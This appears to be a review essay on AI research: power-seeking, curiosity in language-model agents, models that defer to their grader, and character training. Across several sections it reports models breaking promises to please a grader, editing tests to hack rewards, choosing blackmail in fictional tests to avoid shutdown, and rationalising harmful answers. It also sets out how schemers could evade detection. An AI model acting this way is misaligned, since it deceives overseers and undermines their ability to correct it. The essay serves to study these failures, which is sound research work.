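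Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but he says that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be plenty to worry about. That is a reasonable point about risk, but an estimate of 50 per cent would have to be based on evidence about how developers train such agents.

### Seeking power for its own sake

In a forum post written as TurnTrout, Turner also argues, without counting goals, that training could give agents an intrinsic desire for power. He expects people to train AI agents to complete tasks reliably. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, access or computing time, so he argues that training will repeatedly reward power-seeking. He thinks there is a decent chance that this will strengthen a tendency to gain power for the AI's own sake, as well as for the user's benefit.

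This follows the same reasoning as his argument about reward. An agent that has repeatedly gained access may have learned to seek it whether or not the task calls for it. The students who stopped doing puzzles when Deci stopped paying them may be a human parallel, if they had come to want the payment that at first only came with the task.

TurnTrout predicts that it should be easier to steer AI agents towards seeking power than towards other goals. TurnTrout also predicts that agents should seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that don't seem to belong to any larger plan. For example, an agent might buy a little extra computing time just in case, without being able to say what for.

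Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and ordinary instrumental power-seeking. A flexible agent with many kinds of tasks should keep some savings and buy some spare capacity, just as people buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong. He added that every agent must at some point stop deliberating and act. One might say that a muscle intrinsically wants to contract when told to, but it still serves its owner's purposes.

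Gwern is right that these predictions don't separate the two explanations very well. Cannell's example of the nice meal suggests a better test, which is whether the agent ever gives up power it no longer needs. Suppose an agent has finished its task, knows it will have no others, and can either release its spare computing time or accept a small penalty to keep it. An agent that wanted the time only for its tasks should release it. If it kept accepting the penalty across many different situations, that would be good evidence of an acquisitive drive. A single case wouldn't be enough, because the agent might not believe its work was over, or might be following a crude habit of never releasing anything.

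The distinction matters for safety even if the two motives usually produce the same behaviour. A developer can reduce instrumental power-seeking by giving an agent everything it needs for its task, but an agent that had come to want power for its own sake would keep seeking more.

### Curiosity and empowerment are not random goals

A programmer who gives an agent a curiosity bonus or an empowerment reward has chosen one objective. We therefore have to work out what that reward favours in a particular environment, rather than rely on the share of all possible reward functions that favour keeping options open.

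At the fork, an agent that maximises empowerment one step ahead always goes right, because it can reach three different states from the room but only one from the left state. Random goals favour going right only three-quarters of the time. If the agent can wait in the room, it will never go through a door, because each door leads to a place where its empowerment is zero. It therefore keeps its options open without using them, unlike an agent with an ordinary goal.

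If the game restarts after each visit, a curious agent will try all four final states, including the one on the left, and lose interest in each as it revisits them. The theorems for optimal agents don't apply to it directly, because they require each state's reward to be fixed, whereas a novelty bonus changes with experience.

A designer can also choose a reward that favours giving up options. If an agent receives 1 for reaching the left-hand state and 0 for reaching any other, its best policy is to go left and stay there. Three of the four versions of that reward, each with the 1 on a different state, would send the agent right, but it isn't trained on those.

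## Language-model agents that find a solution and do not use it

The agents at the fork all had a reward to maximise, but a language model does most of its early learning without one. In pretraining, it goes through a huge collection of text and learns to predict each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Following the objective in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the error on a text of n tokens is

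error = −(1/n) Σ log π(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gave to the token xᵢ that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "she put the kettle on the stove" and the model gives "stove" a probability of 25 per cent. Its error on that word is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. Training adjusts the network to make "stove" more likely in that position, and when the probability reaches 50 per cent, the error is 1 bit.

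The prediction error is a learning signal, but the model has no actions to choose. "Stove" comes next whatever the model predicts, because someone wrote the text beforehand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this offline learning, because the data already exists, unlike in reinforcement learning. A model in pretraining also can't choose input that is easy to predict, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would, because it doesn't select its training data.

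*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a real reward for predicting text. The model writes out some reasoning and then guesses the next token. It gets a positive reward if the guess is right and zero otherwise, so training strengthens lines of reasoning that led to correct guesses. Ordinary pretraining involves no such trial and error, and calling its low error a reward would only rename the error.

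Pretraining supports the signal claim and counts against the pursuit claim, since a model can learn grammar, facts and a good deal of programming this way. Sutton objected in his interview with Patel that language models have no ground truth, because they don't predict what a person will say in reply to them. Patel answered that one can ask a model for such a prediction. In pretraining, at least, the text supplies the ground truth. In the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Richard Sutton*, one reader argued that a system that only reduces its prediction errors still becomes intelligent. Another argued that an intelligent system's goals can belong to someone else, as a servant's might.

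Developers now add reinforcement learning after pretraining, often with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a unit test scores the answers. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model Magistral Small scored 32.2 per cent on a mathematics competition before this training and 65.8 per cent after it. Researchers still disagree about how much such training adds to what a model learned in pretraining. The agents described below therefore do not show what pretraining can do alone.

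### Learning from people who wanted things

A defender of the pursuit claim can reply that people with drives wrote the text, so the model didn't have to explore. Mathematicians, for example, wrote down proofs because they had wanted to know the answers. This is true, so pretraining doesn't show that knowledge could arise without anyone wanting anything. But the pursuit claim is about the learner, and a learner can gain knowledge from a text without sharing the drives of the people who wrote it.

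The model might pick up the drives along with the facts. Some researchers ask language models which problems are interesting, assuming the models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with an alchemy game. The game had six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 turns, the player chose a potion, tried some ingredients, and found out whether they were right. A surprise test on all the recipes followed. The 175 human players got nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely for its own sake.

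People succeeded on 40 per cent of their turns and got 64 per cent right when tested on the same potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during play but did worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep making it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, learning nearly all the recipes and in several respects choosing potions much as people did. Asking the models to reason step by step made some of them learn more, but telling them to act like the human participants had little effect.

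All five models are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. A model that makes the same potion a hundred times may also have reasonably treated the game as a request for successful potions. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a model acquires human curiosity merely by training on what curious people wrote.

### Answers in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents follow up on useful things they weren't looking for. They planted complete solutions in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the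 complete solution to this task".

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution or its description | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

On AppWorld, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the notice in 97.5 per cent of runs and used the command in 0.5 per cent. Its success rate was 43.1 per cent, hardly better than the 40.5 per cent without a planted solution. The file's name made little difference. On SWE-Bench, the agent opened the file in 7 per cent of runs when its name, in capital letters, labelled it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first.

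Agents used the solution more often on two of the benchmarks when they reasoned for longer. When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its use of the solution rose from 11 to 37 per cent on Terminal-Bench but stayed near zero on AppWorld. Extra tools reduced use. In one agent program on SWE-Bench, adding a file editor to the command line cut it from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around.

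Narrow training also made agents less likely to use planted solutions. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on varied command-line tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version used the planted solution in 3.7 per cent of runs, and the broadly trained version in 6.3 per cent. Without planted solutions, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on the first attempt (43.8 against 34.7 per cent) but slightly less often over ten attempts (62.0 against 64.3 per cent). It had apparently learned to try much the same thing each time. The researchers also tried three kinds of fine-tuning meant to make agents respond to what they found, but none worked.

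Engländer and colleagues conclude that settings that make agents more curious also make them better at ordinary tasks. Their results with different instructions support this. When told to investigate every file it found, gpt-oss-120b used planted solutions most often and also got its best score on ordinary Terminal-Bench, 44.5 per cent compared with 40.0 per cent under the basic instructions. But their results with different tools are evidence against it. The editor that halved the use of solutions raised the score on ordinary SWE-Bench tasks from 5.8 to 50.8 per cent. GLM-4.7 had the highest score they measured on ordinary AppWorld, 63.3 per cent, but used AppWorld's planted solution in only 0.3 per cent of runs, so an agent can evidently be good at these tasks without being curious in this sense.

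### Could it be honesty?

To see whether the agents were ignoring the solution on purpose, the researchers had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning in runs where they had seen the solution but not used it. GLM-4.7 found no run in which an agent suspected a trap. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agent stated a preference for its own approach in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of these runs. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 78 per cent of them, and in another 21 per cent it mentioned the solution and moved on.

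If the agents had left solutions unused because of scruples, they should also have been harder to persuade. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect on whether anything it had seen was relevant raised its use of the Terminal-Bench file from 37 to 53 per cent, and telling it to run the file raised use to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because an honest agent may use an answer when it has permission.

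Honesty therefore seems an unlikely explanation for most of these runs, though it isn't quite ruled out. A model's written reasoning can omit some of its reasons, and training against cheating on tests might teach a model to ignore such files without mentioning them. The test covered only gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. A newer model might notice the file and decline to use it on principle, and its low score would then be weak evidence that it lacks curiosity.

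The result also bears on the acquisition claim, because a free answer is a resource, and an agent with a strong drive to gather resources should at least have looked at it. But these agents mostly didn't notice it, so the result doesn't show what they would do with a resource they had recognised.

### Five conditions for a curious agent

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that today's language-model agents explore "stochastically". One of the co-authors is Schmidhuber, who built the curious controller of 1991. Once training is over, a model's weights are fixed, so the same input always gives the same probabilities for the next token. Drawing many answers, searching through branches of reasoning or adding documents changes the input or the sampling, but leaves the model as it was. Amayuelas and colleagues would call a system curious only if it meets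 the first four of these conditions, and would add the fifth when nobody has given it a question:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context, the text it can take in at once.
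5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. A stochastic explorer thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious explorer works out which experiment would best separate the hypotheses. Suppose two are equally likely and both predict that the material will melt at 200 degrees. Heating it won't help the agent choose between them. If only one predicts that the material conducts electricity, a reliable conductivity test provides one bit of information, which is enough to show which hypothesis is right.

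Amayuelas and colleagues discuss three objections. The first is that a model's predictions improve as its context fills up, even though its weights don't change. They largely accept this, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that the improvement disappears with the context. The second is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that interacting isn't enough, and cite Engländer and colleagues. The third is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. They reply that it does so during training, too early to help with what the agent has just seen. Sutton has a similar concern and, according to Sequoia Capital, has co-founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

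The objection about context seems the most serious. An agent that keeps notes in a file can carry a lesson beyond its context, and Amayuelas and colleagues allow that this kind of memory could count. The study of planted solutions also gives little support to their reply about tools, because it measured whether agents opened a file, not whether their predictions improved. They say that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is more cautious than their general claim about current agents.

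They propose tests that could settle particular cases. For example, an experimenter could offer an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task, but one would teach it more. A curious agent should prefer the informative action, and the preference should vanish when the experimenter removes whatever rewards learning. Some systems already come close to meeting the conditions. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them, and picks actions according to its prediction errors. It does this without changing the language model's weights, but people still specify what its hypotheses are about.

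Agents can explore more widely without a reward for curiosity. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on records of agents working at a command line. Developers usually train a model to predict only the agent's commands in such records, but Zhang and colleagues trained some models to predict the computer's responses too. They then gave all the models the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only finished tasks. Given sixteen attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the larger model solved 27.0 per cent of tasks when it had been trained to predict responses and 23.6 per cent when it hadn't. The version trained to predict responses did slightly worse on single attempts, so the gain came from trying a wider range of commands.

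### Rewarding a model for being sure

A reward that comes from inside the model can also work against inquiry. He, Zuo and colleagues studied rewards based on a model's own confidence, which require no answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe one version in which the model answers a question several times and gets a reward for each answer that agrees with the most common one. If that answer has probability p, and training goes as far as the reward favours, its new probability is

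p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how freely training can change the model. With k at 3, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 67 per cent, then 86, then 95. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

The researchers trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it improved as much as a model rewarded for correct answers, because its most common answer was often right. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With the most stable settings the researchers could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Other confidence rewards also failed. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which led to very short answers because each extra token lowers the product. Others led the model to repeat itself.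 When the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases.

Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse. The model improved on other problems after training on 32 questions where its most common answers were nearly all wrong, so the gain can't have come from learning those answers. He and colleagues got steadier progress on number puzzles by having the model check its solutions, which is much easier than finding them.

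These confidence rewards are intrinsic in the reinforcement learning sense, but they are nearly the opposite of a curiosity bonus. Schmidhuber's learning-progress reward goes to an agent for improving its predictions about the world, whereas a confidence reward goes to a model for agreeing with itself. Orseau's remark that an agent can't learn from a signal it wrote itself also applies here, although such a signal can draw out what the model already knows.

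### Better experiments than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design experiments, provides the best evidence of capable inquiry. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each run had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

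If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but that made almost no difference to the comparison. The multiplier does not count how much the model thinks between experiments, although more thinking improved the results of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0. Even so, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

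This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language-model agents only sample at random, because an agent that ignored its observations could hardly beat experts at choosing the next experiment. The older agents that found solution.sh and did not use it may therefore be a poor guide to current ones. The comparison isn't direct, though, because a researcher in TasteVal expects every result to matter, while nobody expects to find the answer in a folder.

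The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in 540 of the models' final submissions, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

The problems also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. In almost every run with the scoring method hidden, the model built its own test data to find out how well it was doing. Nobody had told it to collect this information, but it did so to help with the task.

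Choosing a question is a different skill, and the evidence on it is weaker. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers and let them propose their own experiments. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only about 5 per cent opened a new direction. The study did not show that the proposals the models preferred were better than the ones they wrote first. Kanke did not give human researchers the same task, and most of their proposals might also be small extensions of papers they had just read.

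### Does capable inquiry need a curiosity drive?

A learning agent probably doesn't need an acquisitive drive to answer a question that somebody else has set. Opus 5.5 had a task, and finding things out was a means of doing it. If curiosity bonuses mainly make up for a learner's limitations, as Singh and colleagues argued, a model that can work out which experiment will be most useful may not need one. TasteVal doesn't show whether Anthropic rewarded exploration during training, so it doesn't prove that a model could acquire this skill without a bonus. It also doesn't show that the model wants nothing, since reinforcement learning may lead some models to seek reward.

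It is less clear whether a system would investigate anything if nobody asked it to. Kanke's models proposed questions because they were instructed to. An agent would show a curiosity drive if it had spare time and no instruction to explore, but kept using some of that time on things its task didn't require. People do this constantly, which is how they find answers they weren't looking for. But a developer who wants an agent to notice more can get part of the way by instructing it to investigate every file. That instruction ends with the task and doesn't give the agent a lasting appetite for information.

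## An OpenAI model that came to follow its grader during training

A language model may do what its developers want because they want it, or because it expects a grader to score it well. We can't tell which motive it has from a high score, and a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader also changes its behaviour. Reward-seeking depends on such beliefs, so the experiment tests for it directly. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

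### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to give a model a belief is to state it in the prompt, but the model may not believe it or may suspect a test. In one trial, a model concluded that a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers written as if the belief were true. The documents described the grader's preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

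At first, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time, which didn't work. For example, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Similarly, a model may adopt the grader's favourite style only because it assumes that users like that style.

They solved this by giving the grader and users conflicting preferences and training two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. If the first writes comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, behaviour has shifted 50 percentage points towards the grader. A model that followed users would show a negative shift.

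Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so the main measure uses log-odds:

Δ = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

Here R₁ is how often a behaviour occurs when the model believes the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and R₂ is how often it occurs when the model believes the reverse. A difference between 50 and 60 per cent gives a Δ of 0.41, while a difference between 89 and 99 per cent gives 2.50.

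To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and training had moved it towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that a change in Δ between two versions of a model is better evidence than a single value.

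### A promise to a supervisor

They then tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the released model. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

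The shift towards the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training whichever party the grader was paired with. Results for pairings without the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about. The growth was clear on the short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tests.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict over honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

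| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word. It then made the promise and broke it by using the tool. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

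The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so the ones about a grader that rewards finished tasks didn't teach it to lie. The other set changed its behaviour, making it keep its word 91 per cent of the time. The checkpoint seems to have assumed by default that graders reward finished tasks, which was probably true of most of its training.

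### Models that had learned to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, as the NetHack agent did when it hallucinated the oracle. A model can do this out of habit, without thinking about reward, for example by always skipping difficult tests. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether learning to hack also makes a model more reward-seeking in general.

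Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained with RLVR on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The average shift towards the grader was 86 points in the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the hacking version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. These figures are for one coding style on the short Python problems, though most of the other comparisons went in the same direction. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

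The o3 result goes against the spirit of Turner's prediction about ordinary training, because nobody set out to make the model follow its grader. But it doesn't refute the prediction, because the model never had to choose between reward and finishing the task in the promise test, and Turner defines a reward optimizer by that choice. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

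A more charitable reading is that the model was trying to serve OpenAI all along. OpenAI builds its own graders, so a model might reasonably treat a grader's scores as better evidence of the company's wishes than anything its leaders say. This reading would explain some of the coding-style results, but it fits the transcript less well, because there the model knew what leadership wanted and called its own plan deception.

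The evidence that the gap grew comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, so if they found nothing in a new model, they wouldn't know whether the model or the documents were responsible. Small differences between the documents might favour one party over another, but every checkpoint read the same ones, so this can't explain the growth.

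Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports, which describe signs of similar thinking in newer Claude models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where it never mentioned one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This result is stronger evidence than a transcript because it suggests that some of the model's success in training depended on representing the grader.

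Such a model can also misjudge what a grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model in a safety test may recognise the test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

### Why training might favour a reward-seeker

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a general explanation of how this could happen. It treats a model as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what the model does. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces.

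Suppose a coding model earns a point for each of ten tests its program passes, and one of the tests is wrong. A model whose only goal is to write correct code passes nine. Three other kinds of model pass all ten: one whose goal is a high score, one with two unrelated habits (writing good code and satisfying any test that contradicts the instructions), and one that has a long-term goal and plans to score well until its developers release it. Training responds to the scores, so it favours these three over the first model but doesn't favour any one of the three over the others.

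Mallen and Shlegeris call these three types fitness-seekers, kludges and schemers. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together score well. A schemer has some other goal that being selected would help it reach later. Reward-seeking is therefore only one of the ways a model can do well in training.

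A wide variety of training tasks should favour fitness-seekers and schemers. A model facing an unfamiliar kind of task has no habit that applies, but it may be able to work out what would score well, and each time this succeeds, training strengthens the general motive. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few habits may be enough, and habits are quicker because the model needn't reason about its grader. Training also can't reinforce a trick the model never tries, which is probably why many models finish training without finding every available hack.

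Mallen and Shlegeris's model is compatible with too many outcomes. If o3 had become less sensitive to its grader, they could have said that training had favored a kludge. But their reasoning suggests a test. Developers could train some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, then see whether the more varied training produces more reward-seeking.

### Wanting a score and wanting power

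Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides this group further. One type seeks the highest reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Another seeks only the return that will reinforce its current action. A third seeks influence over what the AI does after its developers deploy it, even if that means getting less reward.

Developers could use an "honest test" to tell the first and third types apart. In an isolated setting, they would truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward now should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence should refuse, because it could lose its place by accepting. Redwood Research worries that developers who keep removing the models they catch will be left with the ones that hide. The test may also fail because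 a model may not believe the offer is honest.

None of these motives is the same as wanting long-term power. A model that only wants full marks on its current coding task has no use for a data centre next year. A schemer might well want one, because long-term power helps with almost any long-term goal. The difference shrinks if a reward-seeker treats all its work as one episode, since taking control could then be the surest way to protect its score. A model that wants influence might also seize lasting control if it could, because nobody could then remove it. These arguments concern hypothetical agents, and the o3 tests gave the model no opportunity to acquire anything.

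Mallen and Shlegeris mention that training may also strengthen a tendency to gather resources more directly, if gathering them in coding tasks regularly leads to reward. This resembles Turner's argument that agents could come to seek power for its own sake. That tendency alone wouldn't earn the maximum reward, because a model that collects computing time must still do something useful with it.

### Power-seeking answers that rose and then fell

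A model could come to care more about its grader while showing less interest in power, so researchers need to measure the two separately. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to express aims such as avoiding shutdown in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents with many different goals will have such aims.

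The researchers followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 checkpoints. Its developers had trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RLVR. At each checkpoint, the researchers gave it the same 76 tasks, on themes such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o then judged whether each response showed this kind of instrumental reasoning. These are some of the results.

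| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After paired answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the rise had happened before RLVR began. The peak at step 200 is also less reliable than it looks, because the 12-point jump from 34.2 per cent at step 175 amounts to nine tasks. The later decline is more convincing because it continued over several checkpoints. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5 per cent after training on example answers to 22.4 per cent at the end of RLVR.

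The judging is a serious weakness. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 per cent of responses on average, but on only 55 per cent at the peak. GPT-4o had labelled 46 per cent of the responses at the peak instrumental, so a second judge that ignored the responses would be expected to agree with it on 46 to 54 per cent. The two judges agreed on 88 per cent at the final checkpoint.

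Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the wording of the tasks explained the pattern and found that it did not. However, they cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If the later checkpoints reasoned for longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before reaching a decision, which could explain some of the fall.

The study is evidence against the idea that rewarding a model for correct answers steadily makes it more power-seeking. This result isn't surprising if the rewards come from mathematics and coding problems that involve no threat of shutting the model down. But a response to an imagined scenario is weak evidence about what a model would do with real access. The results don't conflict with the o3 findings, because o3 is a different model and its tests measured deference to a grader.

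### Character training when reward supports it

Besides using task rewards, developers train models to have a certain character, which they often describe in a document called a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

First they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, did about as well. These conversations were much less like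 the blackmail scenario, but they improved behaviour more on a broader set of tests.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, and the models kept getting better. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents and stories also encouraged. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack if its training encouraged hacking.

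### Character training when reward opposes it

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when reward conflicts with a model's character. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, a constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to favour America and to prefer certain cheeses. The original model did neither, so these two rules made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

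They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests before this training and to 82 per cent after 60 steps. The models with a trained character had reached 60 per cent by then and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise, but they still reached 65 per cent. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm took about as long to change, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

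In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training. The paper's title comes from a model that described a shiv as just a small weapon. Training may only have strengthened whatever reasoning led to a rewarded answer, although the result looks like a person making excuses. A model trained to consult its rules has to find a reason to set them aside before it can give that answer.

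Some of the character survived. Training on hackable coding tasks taught these models to cheat at coding, but on short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. Reward seems to have changed them most in situations like the ones where they received it. Their taste in cheese also mostly survived, but their preference for America often weakened, even when the new training didn't oppose it and even when the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution.

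Khursheed and colleagues also compared three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for its rules, one said that the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The reasons made little difference. This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' results, but the two studies tested different things, since Kutasov and colleagues never rewarded their models for breaking the rules. Loyalty to a country is also an odd reason for avoiding harm, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one small model, once on each version.

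### Permission to cheat

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learns to hack its rewards can also start misbehaving in unrelated situations. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. The model still hacks and receives the reward, but because its instructions now permit the hack, training is less likely to strengthen a tendency to disobey.

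The remedy only partly works. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* reports that MacDiarmid's models became somewhat misaligned even when the prompt permitted hacking, and that they still hacked after training. One possible reason is that a model whose prompt always allows hacking never has to decide whether to hack, so it may learn to hack regardless of the prompt.

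This resembles the nursery experiment, in which a promised certificate put children off drawing but a surprise one did not. In both cases, a reward's effect depended on the circumstances in which it was given as well as on its size.

The comparison has limits. Cognitive evaluation theory explains the children's behaviour by whether a reward makes a person feel controlled, and these experiments don't show that a model feels controlled. Inoculation prompting could work even if the model never notices the reward, because the prompt may change which computations produce the hack and therefore which ones training strengthens. The psychologists also rewarded children for something they already liked and then stopped the rewards, whereas these researchers rewarded models for something their developers didn't want.

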